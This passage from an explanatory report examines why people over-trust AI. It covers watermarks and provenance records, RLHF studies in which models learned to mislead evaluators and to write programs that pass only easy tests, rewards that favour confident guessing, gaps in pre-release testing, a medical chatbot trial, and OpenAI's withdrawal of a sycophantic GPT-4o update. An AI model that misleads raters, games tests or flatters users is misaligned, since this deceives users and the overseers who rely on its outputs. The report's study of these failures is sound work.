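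3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links this key to its owner, such as the camera's manufacturer.
4. When someone opens the file later, their software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature with a matching public key, and checks that a trusted body issued the certificate.
5. If someone edits the file with a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

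When all these checks succeed, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but still has to trust the signer. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image from elsewhere. Even a camera that works perfectly can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the record will correctly state that the camera took the photograph.

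Records also go missing easily. A screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many websites remove it when someone uploads a file. Most genuine photographs have never had one. So although a valid record is informative, viewers can conclude almost nothing from a missing one.

A watermark is part of the content, so it is harder to remove by accident. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple method for text. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each according to its probability. Before each pick, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves in a way that looks random. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green tokens.

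In text without the watermark, about half of the tokens will be green by chance. If 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green, the watermark is almost certainly there, because this would happen by chance less than once in a hundred million texts. But in a text of only 20 tokens, the same share of green tokens (14, or 70%) would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the method needs a reasonably long text. It also works badly where there is only one sensible next word, as in a quotation or some computer code, because the program can't favour a green token without making a mistake.

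Google DeepMind's SynthID uses a more elaborate method for text, and it marks images with small pixel changes that a trained detector can find but people can't see. None of these marks is permanent. Rewriting a watermarked text with a second model changes most of the tokens, which makes the watermark harder to detect. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out. A text without a watermark may therefore come from a person, from an AI that doesn't use one, or from an AI whose text somebody has reworded.

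Neither technique can show that an output is correct. The division of tokens into green and red ignores meaning, so if someone changes "approved" to "rejected" in a watermarked text, the count of green tokens changes by two at most. A signed record would reveal that edit, because the hash would no longer match, but a developer's software can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. If the chatbot in the opening section watermarked its answers, the 90 right ones and the 10 wrong ones would all carry the same mark.

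## Does training make models more convincing than they are correct?

Training can make a language model more convincing without making it more correct if the people or programs rating its answers can't tell which answers are correct. When they can, training usually improves accuracy. Developers also tend to score models in ways that favour a guess over "I don't know", which encourages confident answers to questions the model knows little about.

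### How training on approval works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. The developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
2. The model answers many prompts, and people rate the answers or pick the better of two.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
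4. The first model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the first model so that it produces more of what scores well.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant in which an AI does the rating in step 2. Either way, being correct raises an answer's rating only if the rater notices that it is correct.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 65% of all answers. The table shows two ways to raise this approval rate to 75%.

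| | Correct answers | Approval of correct answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval | Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 20 |
| More persuasive | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 |
| More accurate | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 12 |

A developer who looks only at approval can't tell the second model from the third, even though raters approve two and a half times as many wrong answers from the second.

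Training on approval favours accuracy here because, before training, a correct answer is 50 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one. This advantage shrinks to 30 points once wrong answers become more persuasive, and it would vanish if raters couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones at all.

### Do models learn to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how often they judged wrong outputs to be correct.

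| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators spent about as much time on the outputs after training as before, so they hadn't become lazier. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs had become harder to read but better at passing the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

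*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) challenges the earlier paper's reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage to about a tenth of the average passage length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded.

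Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading setups, with a newer model and the full text. This time, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they can't say how persuasive the remaining wrong answers were.

They blame the missing text for the original result, but their own experiments complicate this. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and they still found no *reward hacking*, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition is rather narrow, since it would also exclude the persuasive model in the first table, whose accuracy stays the same.

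In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, the original researchers say that many companies also have to cut long texts and that real raters have no time to check long sources. The second point has some merit, but a rater who skims a passage still has more information about it than a reward model that was never given it.

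The increases of about 24 points in the reading task are therefore a poor guide to commercial models. The programming result is more reliable, although the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Both sides accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. This has happened in products trained on users' reactions, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

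### Longer answers and better formatting

Raters can also favour features that have little to do with correctness. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were long, assertive or flattering. In another study they cite, researchers used a reward model built from users' votes on a question-and-answer site to train a language model, and the language model's answers became longer and worse.

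Using AI judges instead of people doesn't remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that AI judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models to debate makes them exploit AI raters less.

Leaderboards that rank models by people's preferences can correct for style statistically. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The usual ranking gives each model a score *s* and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B are *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>. The correction adds a term for style:

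log-odds that A wins = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *b*(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *x* is the length of an answer, and *b*, which is estimated from the data, is the advantage that extra length brings. Similar terms can account for headings, lists and bold text. If model A wins 60% of all comparisons but only half of those in which the two answers are equally long, the two models score equally after the correction.

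This correction works for any subject, but it assumes that length has no value, when a longer answer may be better because it explains more. It also doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one of the same length and format, so it does nothing about invented statistics.

Developers can instead correct for length during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the answer's length. *Rufus-Air* also notes that reward scores are noisy, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

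### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

An assistant that doesn't know the answer could say so. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023, on tasks ranging from addition and anagrams to geography and science. The researchers classed each response as correct, wrong or avoiding the question.

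Larger models and those tuned to follow instructions gave more correct answers, and the tuned ones were also less sensitive to changes in wording. But the tuned models avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. Models also didn't reliably avoid more questions as the questions got harder. Volunteers who judged the answers typically mistook 10% to 40% of the wrong ones for correct, according to Engadget's report on the study.

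The older models were not necessarily more honest, though. Much of their "avoidance" was text that didn't answer the question, while tuned models' avoidant responses were more often some form of "I don't know." The decline also occurred in the BLOOM family, whose tuned models were trained on example tasks without human ratings, so training on such ratings can't be the only cause.

Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that some errors begin when a model learns to predict text, because isolated facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

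Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right, so it will outscore a model that admits it doesn't know any. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

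They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. If a model has a probability *q* of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*k* on average. Guessing then beats "I don't know", which earns zero, only if

*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

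Newer models vary widely in how often they guess. The table gives results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The first two rows come from OpenAI's summary of the argument, also called *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The other rows are derived from scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

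| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini is newer than o4-mini and declines to answer far more often, so the trend Zhou and colleagues found is not inevitable. But three of the four larger models still answered nearly every question. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of those four, yet a one-point penalty for each error would put it ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Newer models have replaced all of these, and error rates on obscure questions are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

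All four larger models scored better when Kalai and colleagues told them about a one-point penalty for wrong answers than when the same penalty was applied without telling them. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, the models did not adjust nearly enough, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to about 14%, but also cut correct ones from 49% to 42%. A developer who cares only about accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it removes about four wrong answers for every correct one it loses.

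This shows what the tests reward, but not how much they lead developers to build models that guess. Three of the four researchers on the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and a company can choose to value other things besides benchmark scores. Engadget also suggests a commercial motive, because customers may think less of a chatbot that often admits ignorance. Approval training could also encourage guessing. If raters in the first example approved only 20% of "I don't know" answers, even a wrong guess would be approved more often, because they approve 40% of wrong answers.

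### Training models to admit uncertainty

Developers can reward a model for declining when it would otherwise be wrong. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another copy that lost a point for declining as well as for a wrong answer. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

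| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with the three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training only for correct answers eliminated "I don't know" responses, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Compared with that training, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 points but reduced wrong answers by two-thirds. Users would have more reason to believe the model when it did answer, because it would be right 60% of the time instead of 37%.

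The method compares several responses to the same question. If the model declines once and answers wrongly every other time, declining scores above the average, so training makes declining more likely. If one of the responses is correct, declining may score below the average, and training then makes it less likely. The model can therefore learn to decline mainly when it doesn't know the answer.

This doesn't always work. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward can make a model decline to answer too often early in training. Once it declines every time, all its responses to a question earn the same reward, so there is nothing to compare and it stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) describes similar failures.

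It also describes an alternative by Damani and colleagues, who have the model state its confidence and reward it for both correctness and *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 60% of the time when it says it is 60% confident. The reward is reduced by the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%, so it earns more reward by stating its true accuracy. This could help repair damage from RLHF, which Zhou and colleagues say can ruin calibration.

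Such training needs questions with known answers. It has worked on factual questions and in mathematics. In mathematics, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The training is harder to apply to a long report, where the model may know some facts and guess others.

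### Answers that a computer can check

In some fields, developers can reward correctness directly. Software can run a program against tests, compare a numerical answer with the known solution or check a formal proof. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of approval, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators far less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because its training had not rewarded good explanations.

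Training for correct answers also beat RLHF in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 36.7% of questions correctly after training for correct answers, compared with 20.7% after RLHF. When it could consult retrieved documents, it scored 52.2% compared with 42.9%. Some of this advantage is expected, since only training for correct answers rewarded exactly what the researchers measured.

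A check can only catch errors in what it covers. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate evaluators who wrote only two or three simple tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed an evaluator's first test. A proof checker leaves much less room for errors to go unnoticed, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author claims.

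Most of what people ask a chatbot for cannot be checked this way. No program can establish whether a contract summary omits an important clause, or whether advice about a difficult colleague is sound. *Rufus-Air* therefore uses separate stages for reasoning and coding, followed by a stage in which a reward model scores the answers. A model trained this way can become more accurate at mathematics and programming while its advice improves only to the extent that the reward model scores advice accurately.

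## Why do tests before release miss the problem?

Most tests before release measure how often an AI system is right when it works alone. No users take part, so the results can't show how many of the system's mistakes people will accept, or how much of its good advice they will miss. An average score can also hide erratic performance, and a very high score sometimes comes from a flaw in the test.

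### Testing a model without its users

This way of testing is standard in research. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers published at leading language processing and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021. Researchers tested a model in 195 of them, using test data of the same kind as the training data in 175 and data of a different kind in only 53. Just 31 papers reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars.

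Such tests suit a researcher who wants to know which learning method works best, but someone deciding whether a hospital should use a model needs different information. Hutchinson and colleagues compare judging a model to asking whether a glass is good. The answer depends on whether you want to give it to a toddler or use it to serve wine to your boss.

They identify six assumptions that people make, often without noticing, when they treat a model's accuracy as a measure of its fitness for use.

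| Assumption | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Only the model's direct consequences matter | How the developer obtained the data and treated the people who prepared it |
| Testers can leave out the model's surroundings | The people who use the output, and how they respond to it |
| The input stops mattering once the model has answered | Errors that cluster in dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road |
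| One number can sum up every effect | Harms and benefits that differ in kind or fall on different people |
| All errors are equally bad | The difference between a trivial mistake and a disastrous one |
| The test data resemble real use | Changes in the world, or in what people use the model for |

Tests before release miss over-trust mainly because they leave out the system's surroundings, which include the user. They also give all errors equal weight, so an obvious mistake counts as much as one that nobody would notice.

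The sample covers research papers from before the chatbot boom, so it can't show how companies test their products now. But companies still use similar tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests of mathematics, coding and chat as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users".

### Medical advice with and without real users

This proxy can fail badly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in a written scenario. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

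Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the list, even if it also included wrong ones.

Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

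The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best action about as often as the people using models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. For example, if a third of the people using models had named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have.

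The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition when it worked alone and when it talked to a participant.

| | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| **Llama 3** | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| **Command R+** | 90.8% | 73.2% |

So about 26 of every 100 correct answers were lost because the model never gave them in the conversation. At least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models alone but did best in conversation. That lead could be due to chance.

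Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. It advised the one who also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to get emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, but a patient may not know that it matters.

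The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line.

Much of this failure came from poor communication and from participants ignoring good advice, not from over-trust. A participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time, twice as often as the real participants. Lenient scoring explains part of that difference, but believing the model more would still have helped.

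There were also some signs of misplaced trust. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants named 1.3 on average, of which 39% were relevant, hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. In this report's terms, they over-relied on some suggestions and under-relied on others, often in the same conversation.

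### Why cheaper tests did not predict this

A developer would probably not have predicted this from the usual tests. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models typically scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human. But their scores on a condition did little to predict how well people would do with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people who used it gave a correct answer.

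The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient who knew the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people found hard. For choosing an action, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

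Simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Real people forget different details and ask different questions, so they rarely all succeed or all fail.

With only ten scenarios per model, this comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. All the simulated patients also came from one 2024 model with one set of instructions. A better simulation might predict more, but a developer can find out whether it works only by comparing it with real people at least once.

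The trial was somewhat artificial. Participants had to describe an illness they had only read about. Real patients can feel their symptoms, though they may also be too frightened to think clearly. The control group also had easy access to a good public health website, so chatbots might compare better in countries without one.

### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people would benefit. No one seems to have repeated the trial with current models and members of the public, but several other studies are relevant.

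*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes tests of newer models with scripted and simulated patients. It argues that medical benchmarks begin too late because they present a case that is already organized, with the important symptoms picked out. A patient has to do this alone. The researchers therefore tested whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. These seem the right things to test, but good results with simulated patients would not guarantee good results with real ones.

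A test without users can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes some of health chatbots' apparent errors in judging urgency to how the test poses the question. These errors might disappear in an ordinary conversation.

Chatbots could also get better at drawing information out of people. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that they trained to ask for missing details. This version showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another. In the main study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order. They rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns.

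This is encouraging, because missing details caused much of the trouble in the 2024 trial. But Sayres and colleagues, who work at Google, measured what participants thought of the chatbot, not whether they reached the right conclusion. People might prefer a chatbot that asks questions because its answers are better or because it seems attentive, and as the previous section showed, we can't tell which from their approval alone.

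People who know what to tell a model can gain a lot from it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one disease, which inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were correct and none of the others were. These students had several years of medical training, so they could probably describe a case and judge the model's suggestions better than most patients could.

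Outside medicine, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with an AI did better than people working alone. The benefit was largest on the hardest problems and for the least able people, and it narrowed the gap in skill by about 59%. In a second dataset, people received advice from an AI but could not discuss it, and they gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong.

So the 2024 trial does not prove that the public can't benefit from chatbots. The same study also found that skill at working with an AI is only moderately related to skill at solving problems alone. This is another reason to test models with people, since developers can't predict how well a model and its users will do together from how well each does alone. Bean and colleagues want developers to run such tests before releasing medical chatbots.

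### What an average score hides

Testing a model on its own can still show a lot about how far people should rely on it, but an average score leaves much of this out. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

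The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, and getting it wrong had to look absurd for a model that can do advanced mathematics.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%, with individual models scoring from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they evidently could answer the questions but did not do so reliably. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between its best and its consistent performance.

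Suppose two models each score 97% on a test of 100 questions. The steady model always gets the same three questions wrong, while the erratic model has a 3% chance of getting a question wrong each time it answers. If a tester asks every question four times and counts only those a model always answers correctly, the steady model still scores 97%, but the erratic one scores about 89% (0.97⁴).

These models need different kinds of checking, and an average score of 97% doesn't tell users which one they have. If they have the steady model, they can learn which questions to avoid, though asking a question again will give them the same wrong answer. If they have the erratic model, they can't tell in advance where it will fail, but they can catch many of its errors by asking twice, because it will rarely be wrong both times.

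Erratic errors also add up over many steps. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and a single error spoils the result, it completes the whole task only 54% of the time. Someone who has watched it do one step well could easily expect much better. The 54% figure assumes that the errors are independent and that nothing catches them, so a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better.

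Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, so their results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. People who use a chatbot only for text should therefore see fewer such failures. But users have little reason to check a model's work on a task that looks trivial, particularly if they have just seen the model do something brilliant.

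### When a high score should arouse suspicion

A score can be so good that the most likely explanation is a faulty test. Suppose researchers test 1,000 methods for predicting an outcome. Only 20 (2%) would score 95% on a sound test. Another 100 (10%) have flawed tests, and half of those also appear to score 95%. Of the 70 methods with a score of 95%, only 20 (29%) have a genuine one.

This depends a lot on how rare real successes are. If 20% of the methods would truly score 95%, then 80% of the 95% scores would be genuine. So a score of 95% deserves little suspicion where most good methods score 94%, but a great deal where no other method has passed 70%. Checking the tests also helps. If an audit of the original 70 methods exposes four-fifths of the flawed ones, 20 of the remaining 30 (67%) are genuine.

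One common flaw is *data leakage*, in which a model learns from information it would not have in real use. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure from medical records will do very well in tests if the records list blood-pressure drugs, because doctors prescribe those after the diagnosis. It will be much less useful for patients who don't have a diagnosis yet.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reported in 2023 that researchers had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at civil war prediction, where some papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When they corrected the errors, most of the advantage disappeared. Such a large improvement on an old and difficult problem should have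 made readers look for a flaw.

Scores can also be too high even when no individual test contains an error. Suppose 100 research groups each test a method on 200 questions, and every method has a true accuracy of 80%. If the methods make independent errors, the best score will be about 87% by luck alone, and the group that gets it is the most likely to publish. Hutchinson and colleagues mention a related risk, that a research community can gradually tailor its methods to a test set that everyone reuses. Error bars would warn readers about the role of luck, but few of the papers in their sample included them.

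For language models, the main worry is *contamination*, where the training text includes the test questions or their answers. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming problems. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory.

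OpenAI also audited 138 of the problems that one of its models had often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests or descriptions that could make even a correct solution fail. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If skill can't get a model past these faults, the model can't legitimately score much above 84%, and a higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers.

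The obvious remedy is to write new questions, as Kelly and colleagues did. They published only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for future models to learn the rest. But each new test takes work, and developers will still choose models partly by their scores on it.

People can also be too suspicious of surprising results. AI has improved so quickly that many of them have been real, and some can't come from leakage, because a model that helps to prove something for the first time has no existing answer to memorise. Kelly and colleagues cite progress of this kind on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, where a computer has checked the proof. The same models still miscount coffee mugs, so a real success in one area is weak evidence about another.

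### How OpenAI came to release a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its usual tests, then withdrew it within days. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

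Sycophantic chatbots encourage over-reliance, and a test of factual knowledge won't reveal this. People often ask a chatbot whether they are wrong, and if it agrees with them regardless, they mistake its agreement for a real check.

According to OpenAI's later, fuller account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

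Before the launch, the company's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, gave generally good results. The company had also run an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy.

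The doubts came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because users had liked it. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

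The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test counted much the same reactions, so a sycophantic update was likely to pass. Suppose 90% of sound updates and 80% of sycophantic ones would pass such a test. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, a pass would raise the probability that the update is sound only from 50% to 53%. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging the model by something other than whether they liked it.

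Including users in a test isn't enough if the test measures only their approval. Bean and colleagues compared people's final answers with a list drawn up by doctors, which showed that people were doing badly. An A/B test has no comparable check. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit their job on a whim, they may well give it a thumbs-up that evening but regret quitting a month later.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public use had revealed in a few days a problem that the tests had missed.

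The company then announced changes to how it approves new models:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests before release will include sycophancy.
- Spot checks by expert testers will count for more in the final decision.
- Some models will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
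- The company will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

It has carried out at least some of this. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, in August 2025, included results on sycophancy.

Letting testers' impressions block a launch is harder than adding a test, because testers will also have doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and each delay has a downside. If OpenAI acts on every doubt, it will hold back good models, but if it acts only on doubts that the numbers support, it will repeat the mistake of April 2025. OpenAI also expects its tests to sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, so users will keep finding some problems before the company does.

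## What gets people to check again?

Several changes to how an AI system presents its answers lead people to accept fewer wrong ones, but most also lead people to reject more right ones. Hardly any studies have tested whether these effects last longer than an hour. Automatic tests and other checks that don't depend on a person staying alert are more reliable, but they cover only some uses of AI.

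### Making people answer first

In medicine and aviation, checklists and enforced pauses make people think before they act. Researchers call the equivalent in software a *cognitive forcing function*. One simple kind hides the AI's answer until the user has given their own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions, suggested a swap. In some versions, participants saw the suggestion immediately. In others, they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

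When the AI named the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time if they faced one of the three obstacles. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the rate fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. There was also no reliable difference between the obstacles, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

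Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. They did much better with an obstacle when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse with one when it was right, by about five percentage points on these figures. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise concludes that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct answers.

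Later tests have been mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants had to answer before they saw any advice. Some of the questions were hard reasoning problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When bad advice contradicted their own answer, people in the control group still followed it 56% of the time. They had good reason to doubt themselves, since participants got only 36% of these questions right on their own, but they still often relied too much on the advice even after answering first.

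*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied the plans that many AI tools now show along with a draft. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Those who only identified assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who only considered changes to a step accepted them most often.

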